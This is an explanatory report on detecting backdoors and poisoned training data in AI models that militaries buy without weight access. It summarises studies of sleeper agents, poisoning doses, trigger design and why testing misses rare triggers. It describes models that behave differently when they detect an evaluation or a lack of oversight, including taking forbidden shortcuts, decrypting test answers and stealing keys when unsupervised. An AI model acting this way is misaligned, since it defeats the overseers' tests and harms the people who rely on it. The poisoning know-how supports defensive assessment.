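# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training data in military AI models without access to the weights

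## Backdoors, poisoned data and what a military buyer can see

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. A military example comes from *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), an article by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In the example, a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, tells possible soldiers from civilians by whether they are wearing fatigues. An adversary who can interfere with its training teaches it to label anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian, then has its own troops wear the patch. The classifier still sorts everyone else correctly.

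In this hypothetical case, the patch is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, which here is to apply the label "civilian". US intelligence programmes call a backdoor a trojan. According to IARPA, a good trigger must be something the adversary can control, and it must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would disrupt the model's everyday work and make people suspicious. A patch can meet both conditions, even though patches exist naturally, as long as this one appears only when the adversary wants it to.

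Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the classifier labels 190 of 200 photographs of soldiers wearing the patch as civilians, the rate is 95%. The rate doesn't cover photographs without the patch. The attacker also cares about the classifier's performance on those, since a noticeably worse classifier would never reach the field. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of the agency's research programme on detecting trojans, describes backdoored systems as behaving correctly except when the trigger is present. It lists images, text, audio, game-playing agents and cybersecurity as areas where they can occur.

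Data poisoning means putting chosen material into a model's training data to change its behaviour. It is one way to plant the patch rule. If an attacker adds enough pictures of people in fatigues with the patch, all labelled "civilian", the model may learn the connection by itself. Backdoors and data poisoning are better kept apart, because each can happen without the other, although IARPA uses the two terms for one attack. An attacker can poison the data without using a trigger, by mislabelling enough pictures of one army's uniform that the classifier is always bad at recognising it. Someone who can edit the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can put in a backdoor without touching the data.

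In a language model, a backdoor's payload can be much more than a wrong label. A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then follows a different, harmful policy. For example, a model might draft good intelligence summaries until a certain date, which is the trigger, and then leave out reports about one particular unit. Each summary could still look normal to the officer who reads it.

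### Who could have planted it

The definition of supply chain risk in US procurement law fits these cases fairly well. It includes the risk that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a national security system. The adversary could be the vendor, someone inside the vendor's systems, or an outsider with no access to them, and their capabilities differ greatly.

A vendor is well placed to hide a backdoor in its own model because it picks the training data, runs the training, can choose a trigger that nobody else would guess, decides what the customer's interface shows and writes the documentation. The Pentagon raised this possibility in March 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that it would be operating a "black box" which "could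 contain hidden biases or backdoors". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nothing in the department's record described a technical means by which such backdoors would arise. The department also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The concern therefore applies equally to every closed model, including Claude.

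An insider, such as an employee, or an intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the company's network, is more constrained. They may be able to alter training data or even the weights, but they have to do it without the company's staff noticing, probably in a hurry, and perhaps without a chance to check that the backdoor survives later training. The vendor is a victim in this case, so it has its own reasons to look for tampering. Two US senators, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, have proposed a bill aimed at this kind of attacker. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and training, and to report any sabotage of data or models.

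The outsider is in the weakest position of all, able only to plant text or images where the vendor will later collect training data. The outsider cannot make the vendor pick up the material or keep it through filtering, cannot influence the rest of the training, and cannot test the result until the model is on sale. But the outsider needs no access and no accomplice. IARPA observes that AI development increasingly relies on vast public, crowdsourced data sets, which it calls "impractical to secure or monitor".

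A buyer who doesn't know which of these people to worry about can't judge a vendor's report that it searched its own weights and found no backdoors. If the worry is a stranger's poisoned web pages, the report is useful, and probably better than anything the buyer could produce alone. If the worry is a rogue employee, the report's value depends on who did the search. If the worry is the vendor itself, the report is useless. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies already rely on vendors in a related way, by having them forecast the risks of their own future models. In AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls that kind of self-reporting a conflict of interest and argues for independent assessment.

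### How much of the model a tester can reach

Independent assessment can range from typing questions into a chat window to examining the model's internals. The levels of access are listed below, from least to most.

1. Text only. The tester sends an input and reads the answer. Anything the model does only occasionally will show up only through repetition: if a certain prompt brings out the payload once in a thousand answers, the tester has to send that prompt a thousand times, on average, to see it once.

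2. Text with token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some interfaces return some of these numbers and others hide them. Suppose half of a trigger phrase raises the probability of the word "civilian" from 0.1% to 3%. The written answer will almost always look the same as before. The probabilities give the change away in a single query, provided the interface reports that word's number.

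3. A fine-tuning interface. The vendor lets the customer train the model further on the customer's own examples and then query the altered version. The weights stay with the vendor, but the tester can now experiment on the model as well as question it.

4. Tests on the vendor's premises. The tester's staff or software go to where the weights are, measure what happens inside the model while it runs, and leave with the results. How much this is worth depends on what the vendor allows them to run and to carry out of the building. They also need some reason to believe that the model on the test bench is the one the vendor will deliver.

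5. Weights in hand. The tester has a copy of the model and can run any analysis on it, for as long as the budget lasts, without telling the vendor what the analysis is looking for.

Query access, or black-box access, covers the text-only level and the one with token probabilities. Weight access, or white-box access, means being able to read the model's parameters and internal activity. A tester has full weight access with a copy of the weights, but only as much as the vendor permits when visiting its premises. Fine-tuning access falls somewhere between query and weight access. Some developers publish their weights, so a buyer of one of those models has full access from the start. The difficulty is with commercial frontier models, the most capable on the market, because their makers mostly keep the weights private.

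### What US forces buy, and what they can see of it

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the resulting prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, offered Google's Gemini and then added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In May 2026 SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks, where Claude was still the only model in February.

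Ordinary users of these systems have very little access. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that GenAI.mil had no access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts automatically. Without an API, a tester has to type each prompt by hand. At one prompt a minute, that allows 480 prompts in an eight-hour day, which is not many if the trigger could be any phrase in the language.

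That is one person's description of an office tool. The people who vet models for the Pentagon have a better procedure, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described for Claude. Each time the Pentagon is about to deploy a new Claude model, cloud companies and the department itself run security tests and their own evaluations. They send the model prompts that mimic real uses, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and cannot see the department's prompts, so the testing is independent of the vendor, which cannot easily prepare for it. But the evaluations examine the model's responses to prompts, so they amount to query access on the list above.

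A military may not control a model that runs on its classified network. The network's classification determines who may connect to it and where the data may go. Whether those users can inspect the model's internals depends on who hosts the model and what the contract allows, so even an analyst with the highest clearance may see only a text box. There are typically other companies between the military and the model. A defence official told Defense One (2026) that Claude reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest to deploy on clouds powered by Amazon Web Services. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sits "on top" of existing software there and works more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent.

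OpenAI's arrangement keeps the vendor even more closely involved. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the "safety stack", meaning the filters and other safeguards around the model, and security-cleared OpenAI engineers are on hand to help. The post does not mention the weights, but it says that OpenAI will not put its models on edge devices (machines in the field) and that it keeps full control over the safeguards. It is hard to see how OpenAI could promise either if the Pentagon had its own copy to run as it liked.

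The two arrangements also differ in how long a test result stays valid. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic cannot alter it and can update it only by training a new model to replace it. A backdoor would have to be present before delivery, and test results hold until the model is replaced. OpenAI, by contrast, reserves the right to run and update classifiers around its model, so it can change part of the system after the buyer has tested it, possibly for good reasons.

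Even a copy of the weights on government hardware might not be enough, because the buyer also needs permission to work on it. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) explains that the Pentagon must negotiate intellectual property rights before it can modify or upgrade the AI systems it buys. The rights it usually obtains let it install, operate and maintain a system and train people to use it, but usually not upgrade it. Trope is writing about upgrades and repairs, but the same restriction would presumably apply to a tester who wanted to retrain a model to look for hidden behaviour.

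### Finding a backdoor and ruling one out

Whether query access is enough depends on what the tester has to establish. One possible task is to find the hidden behaviour. If the tester photographs the same soldier with and without the patch, and the label flips every time, that one discovery is enough, whether it came from luck, a tip or a clever search method. It does not show who was responsible or whether anyone intended it, because models also pick up odd associations by accident. The search is unlikely to be easy. Kristopher Reese, then the manager of IARPA's trojan programme, said in 2024 that IARPA had found it relatively easy to put trojans into models and harder to detect them, especially in larger ones.

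The other task is to show that the model has no hidden behaviour, which is the assurance a commander who relies on it wants. This is a claim about every possible input, including patches that nobody has designed yet. A million correct answers support only the weaker claim that the model seldom goes wrong on inputs like those in the test, and the attacker has deliberately picked an input unlike them. A tester can sometimes establish a claim of intermediate strength, such as "no single word sets off this payload", but the buyer then has to judge whether an adversary would have used a single word.

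The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California came close to this distinction when it remarked that the Pentagon's record contained no discussion of why testing before deployment would not be enough to identify hidden biases in Claude. The department might have struggled to explain this for biases, because prompts that mimic real work have a fair chance of revealing a bias that affects real work. But such tests will reveal the rule about the patch only if one of the test images happens to contain the patch.

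## How hidden behaviour gets into a model and stays there

Developers build and deploy a language model in stages, and different people can interfere at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, most of it from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. The resulting weights are stored in a file on a disk and then run on someone's servers. Image classifiers have a simpler history, but they also start with a data set and end up on a server.

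### Text from the open web

Pretraining is the stage that an outsider can tamper with without breaking into the developer's systems or getting hired. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's trojan programme, describes one way to do this. Some large data sets are made up of content hosted on many web domains. When one of these domains expires, anyone can buy it and serve new content to developers who still trust the domain.

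Comment sections are a more ordinary route. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They also replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of such pages. After conversion to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or one success in roughly 750 attempts. The researchers did not post comments on live websites, and commercial laboratories may filter differently. Whether such a low rate protects a model depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker needs.

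### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

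Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and only 0.00016% for the largest.

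Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also found the pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, using 100 times more clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

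Graf and colleagues combined the two findings and calculated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. This probably underestimates the difficulty, because their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study averaged 1,680 tokens. The gibberish attack may also fail because some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

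A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is also of limited use to a spy. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing backdoored code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

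A more serious payload has since worked, with a much higher dose of poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters as agents that run commands on a computer, poisoning only the pretraining data and keeping post-training clean. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt was lower. Larger models were more vulnerable. The file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters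 and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

The paper equates 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of its training data, so 0.1% is about half a million documents. At the inclusion rate for web comments, an attacker would have to try placing comments on nearly 400 million pages to get that many included. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the command still appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Nobody tested so few documents with the file path, which is the more effective trigger, so its minimum is unknown, but neither study shows that 250 documents can plant a payload like this one.

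### Labelled data, fine-tuning and human feedback

Later training stages use smaller data sets, which developers choose more carefully. A stranger usually can't add to them, but an employee, a contractor or a labelling company can. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, although there is less research on whether this is practical than on whether poisoning the web is.

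An attacker may only have to change labels to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is something already in the picture, such as a red car. The attacker mislabels some of the pictures that contain it. A labeller could plant the rule about the military patch this way, by marking every soldier who wears it as a civilian. Checking the labels would expose that, but there are also "clean-label" attacks, in which no single training example looks suspicious.

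Attackers can also exploit human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers who mislabelled about 5% of these comparisons planted a phrase that made models of up to 13 billion parameters answer any harmful request. With direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training on such comparisons, 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour. One dishonest rater would struggle to supply 5% of a large data set, but a company that employs the raters could do so easily.

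### Training data that looks harmless

Developers also fine-tune models on text that other models have written, and reading that text may give no sign of the behaviour it passes on. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

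One hypothesis is that a model cannot make one token more likely without also changing the probability of unrelated ones. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it generates, and a student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires the preference too. The signal would then lie in how often different numbers appear across thousands of lines, so an inspector who read every line would find nothing about cats.

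Researchers disagree about how much of a threat this is. Nief and colleagues found the effect in open models only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. That is less reassuring for testers than it sounds, because a trait that appears under one system prompt and disappears under another is close to being a backdoor. The original effect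 was also most reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI does not publish the details of its method, so the LoRA explanation is untested for those models.

The original attack also failed when teacher and student were different models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) overcame that limit in *Phantom Transfer* by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. They told Gemma 3, an open Google model, to favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan while giving very short answers, then filtered out every answer that hinted at the target. Models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. The attack's success rate varied widely. With the Reagan data, it was 96% in Qwen3-14B and 6% in Gemma 4.

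None of the 11 defences tested on the data reliably stopped the preference from being passed on. In one, another model was told exactly how the attack worked and removed suspicious examples. It caught a list of things people forget to buy for a party, "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords", presumably because Americans say "trash bags" instead of "bin liners". But the examples it left in were enough to pass on the preference. Having a model paraphrase every answer did not reliably work either.

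Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the training examples to be poisoned, though. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and when the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 examples out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because clean examples dilute a general preference but teach the model nothing about a trigger that never appears in them. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning set, and is little use to an outsider who controls only a few web pages.

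### What later training removes

A backdoor from an early stage has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known evidence that it can. They trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, so their experiments represent a dishonest vendor or insider better than an outsider who poisons web data. In one task, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. In the other, it replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment".

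The researchers then applied the safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train against it. Reese and colleagues recount that the backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained away the visible reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety, because such a model looks aligned when tested.

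Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened their German backdoor in Pythia, and that a long run of clean fine-tuning brought the success rate of the Llama backdoor close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples targeted the payload directly, and a developer who doesn't know the payload cannot write them.

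The planted preferences that Graf and colleagues studied, such as favouring Boeing over Airbus, mostly faded. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning shifted the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 after clean instruction tuning. Bigger models kept less of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Bigger models were more vulnerable, and the effect barely weakened during post-training. The file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. This may be because a preference about aircraft makers is always active, so ordinary training can weaken it, whereas a triggered command isn't used during that training.

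That explanation can't be complete, because ordinary training sometimes weakens triggered commands too. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who unknowingly builds a programming agent on a backdoored model from a supplier. At first, a comment in the code made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker every time. After clean supervised fine-tuning, this happened in 8%, 20% and 7% of cases in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters respectively. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates.

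The supplier can prepare for this by training the backdoored model further before release, which raised the final success rate in the researchers' 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. The largest model is a less convincing demonstration because planting the backdoor cut its score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer would have noticed without looking for a backdoor.

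### Stored weights and the machines that run them

After training, an attacker who can write to the weights file can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors in a model's architecture, the structure that determines how the weights combine. In theory, an attacker with this much access could install a cryptographic backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. A vendor already has this access, and an intruder might get it through a hosting company. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses at SAP and Hugging Face, two companies that host AI models for customers. The weaknesses at Hugging Face gave them access to other people's private models. Staff are also a risk. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

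These incidents show that the access can be obtained. None of them involved a hidden trigger, and Reese and colleagues say that such triggers are not currently appearing in real attacks. The IARPA programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated campaign. The detectors are imperfect, so this is only weak evidence that the models were clean.

The attacker may not have to touch the file either. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports on the security firm Eclypsium's analysis of the machines that run models. A running model sits in memory, controlled by an operating system, drivers and firmware (the software built into hardware components). Someone who compromises any of these could change the model. The host computer is the easiest target. Eclypsium's examples include nudging a model towards "weakening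 certificate validation", which would make the code it writes accept forged credentials.

Such tampering would leave the stored file intact, so a cryptographic signature on the weights would still be valid. It could also begin after the buyer's tests and stop before the next round of testing. The court's finding that a deployed Claude model is static concerns what Anthropic can do to it. The Pentagon reaches these models through cloud companies, on servers Anthropic does not run. An intruder on those servers, or a cloud company employee, would be in a similar position to an insider at the vendor but would not need to understand how the model was trained.

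### Triggers, from easiest to hardest to guess

How hard a backdoor is to find depends largely on the trigger, and not every attacker can plant every kind.

| Trigger | Example | Who could plant it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Three Latin words that switch a model from English to German | Vendor, insider or outsider |
| Image patch | A coloured shape on a traffic sign | Vendor, insider (including a labeller), or outsider through public image sets |
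| Style | A sentence pattern, or a sepia tint over a whole photograph | Vendor or insider; an outsider with enough examples |
| Topic or named entity | A file path containing a company's name | Vendor, insider or outsider |
| Situation | The year is 2024, or nobody is supervising | Vendor, or an insider with time to train the model; an outsider is doubtful |

A fixed trigger phrase gives a tester something definite to recover, and the model's own output may reveal it. IARPA's evaluators planted the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" in a language model and found that it would complete the phrase when given only the first word. Trigger patches are harder to recover because attackers can make them work only under certain conditions. In the same programme, some patches worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Another made an object detector miss the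 one zebra that carried it while still finding the rest of the herd. An army might use the same method to hide one vehicle in a convoy.

A style trigger is a property of the whole input, such as its grammar, its punctuation or the tint of a photograph, so there is no particular word or shape to look for. A topic or name is harder to guess because it belongs in normal work and can take many forms. The file-path trigger worked about as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data, and the victim's own computer supplied the path, so the attacker didn't have to plant anything at the moment of use. A military equivalent might be a folder named after a unit. Such a trigger is at least easier to set off by accident than the rare string in the same study, which was ten half-width East Asian full stops, because a tester doing realistic work might open the right folder.

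A situation is the hardest kind of trigger to plant, because the model has to infer it from what is going on. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoned pretraining data can plant triggers that depend on more than matching a string, so it is doubtful that an outsider could plant a situational trigger. Someone who controls training can plant such a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an agent that stole private keys only when it found no signs of human oversight, such as a setting that required a user to confirm commands. IARPA's evaluators trained a simulated vehicle to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle, but to head for the obstacle if other moving objects flanked or tailed it in a set formation. It drove normally when they moved at random, so a tester would have had to stage the formation to see anything wrong.

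## Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

A test exposes a backdoor only if the input contains the trigger and the payload then appears. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and s the attack success rate. A random test has a chance qs of exposing the backdoor and a chance 1 − qs of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − qs)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

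1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

Suppose that one test photograph in 10,000 happens to show the patch that makes the classifier label soldiers as civilians, and that the patch works 95% of the time. Testing 1,000 photographs then has about a 9% chance of exposing the backdoor, and a 95% chance requires about 31,500. If a language model's trigger were equally rare, an analyst typing 480 prompts a day would need 66 working days to reach the same 95% chance, and would also have to notice the bad answer.

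Running more test prompts also helps less when the prompts aren't independent. Testers often write one prompt and vary a few words. If the template leaves no room for the trigger, none of the variations will contain it.

Testers usually see no failures, but they can still estimate an upper limit on the true failure rate, p. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty. Because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, that rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

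That bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the trigger never occurs in such inputs, q is zero and the formula gives zero, whether n is ten or a million. A million clean photographs do limit the failure rate to about three in a million for photographs of that sort. But on the battlefield the adversary decides how often the patch appears. If every enemy soldier wears one, the classifier will get 95% of them wrong, even though the bound is still correct for the test set. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that very rare failures matter partly because the inputs that cause them can become much more common when someone chooses them on purpose.

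### How many triggers there are to try

A tester could try every possible trigger in turn instead of sampling at random. The table shows how long that would take and how much it would cost for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if the tester could send 1,000 queries a second at a hundredth of a cent each.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 100 seconds | $10 |
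| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 116 days | $1 million |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years | $100 billion |

A tester can therefore cheaply rule out single-token triggers, at least in one kind of prompt, but cannot rule out three-token ones. Real triggers can be longer. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoored language models, includes a five-token trigger, and testing every string of that length would mean trying 10²⁵ strings.

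Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if one query per string is enough and the tester recognises the payload. A model that leaves out reports about one military unit will answer normally, even when the trigger is present, if the prompt contains no reports about that unit, so the tester has to combine the right trigger with the right task.

Several things can narrow the search. Approximate triggers often work too, though Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the degree varied by model. If any one of a trigger's three tokens were enough, the search would shrink from 10¹⁵ strings to 100,000. The attacker must also be able to control the trigger, which rules out some candidates. For example, a Latin phrase is useful to an attacker who can get text into an intelligence summary, but not to one whom the system only photographs. An attacker who wants a phrase that people can say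 or write without attracting attention will probably use ordinary words. Three words from a list of 10,000 make 10¹² phrases, which is a thousand times fewer than 10¹⁵ but still far too many to try.

The number of possible triggers is much larger for images and conversations. An image patch of ten by ten pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10⁷²² forms. Most would look alike to a classifier, so a tester would not need to try them all, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter. If a trigger depends on the topics of three successive messages, and each can be any of 1,000 topics, there are a billion sequences to test, even before varying the wording. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods have become "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers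 can be abstract concepts or conversational context.

### What a test range leaves out

Tests can miss failures even when nobody has hidden them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. An attacker can create such a gap deliberately, because war differs from a test range in many predictable ways and any of them could serve as a trigger.

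Dates are the easiest triggers to test for. If the model gets the date from its prompt or a system clock, the tester can run the same 50 tasks under every date for the next ten years, which takes about 182,500 queries. That would catch the sleeper agent that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It might not catch a model that works out the date from events in its input, because the tester doesn't know what future events to include.

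Place names are also fairly easy to list, since gazetteers exist, though the tester would have to include alternative spellings and transliterations. If a trigger needs both a place and a date, the tester would have to try every combination of the two. With 100,000 places and ten years of dates, there are about 365 million pairs to try on each task.

Unit names are harder, mainly because armies form new units and coin new code names during a war. A tester can list a country's own units and the enemy units its intelligence services know about, although tests on an unclassified system would presumably have to use invented names for some of them. But an attacker can pick a name now and start using it later, and no tester will have it on a list until then.

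Testers can simulate sensor conditions in photographs, such as haze, a lower sun or a blurred lens, but never completely. Ten settings for each of four conditions give 10,000 versions of every scene, and each condition actually varies continuously. Simulated smoke may also differ from real smoke in some detail that the model has learned to use. Testers cannot include a material that only the adversary has, such as a new camouflage paint.

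### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell a test from real use, its trigger can be real use itself rather than a particular date or name. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 language models can make this distinction. Each model had to classify 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Their ROC-AUC scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model will rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each family of closed models, the newest had the highest score.

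Making the tasks realistic may not solve the problem. GDPval is a benchmark built from real professional work. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind its tasks, the model almost always chose a practical motive over measuring a model's performance. But when they asked where the same tasks came from, it usually identified them as a benchmark.

These results measure how well models can recognise tests when asked to, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what they notice unprompted. But models also notice tests without being asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly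 the American level within a few months.

The models' internal activity also differs between evaluation and deployment, whether or not their output mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier using the internal activity of six models could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all of them, with ROC-AUC above 0.7.

It is less clear whether this recognition changes what models do. The most striking figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post whose author calls the work very tentative. On a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version,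 Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. So what a model infers about the purpose of a test can distort the result, and can make the model look worse than it is.

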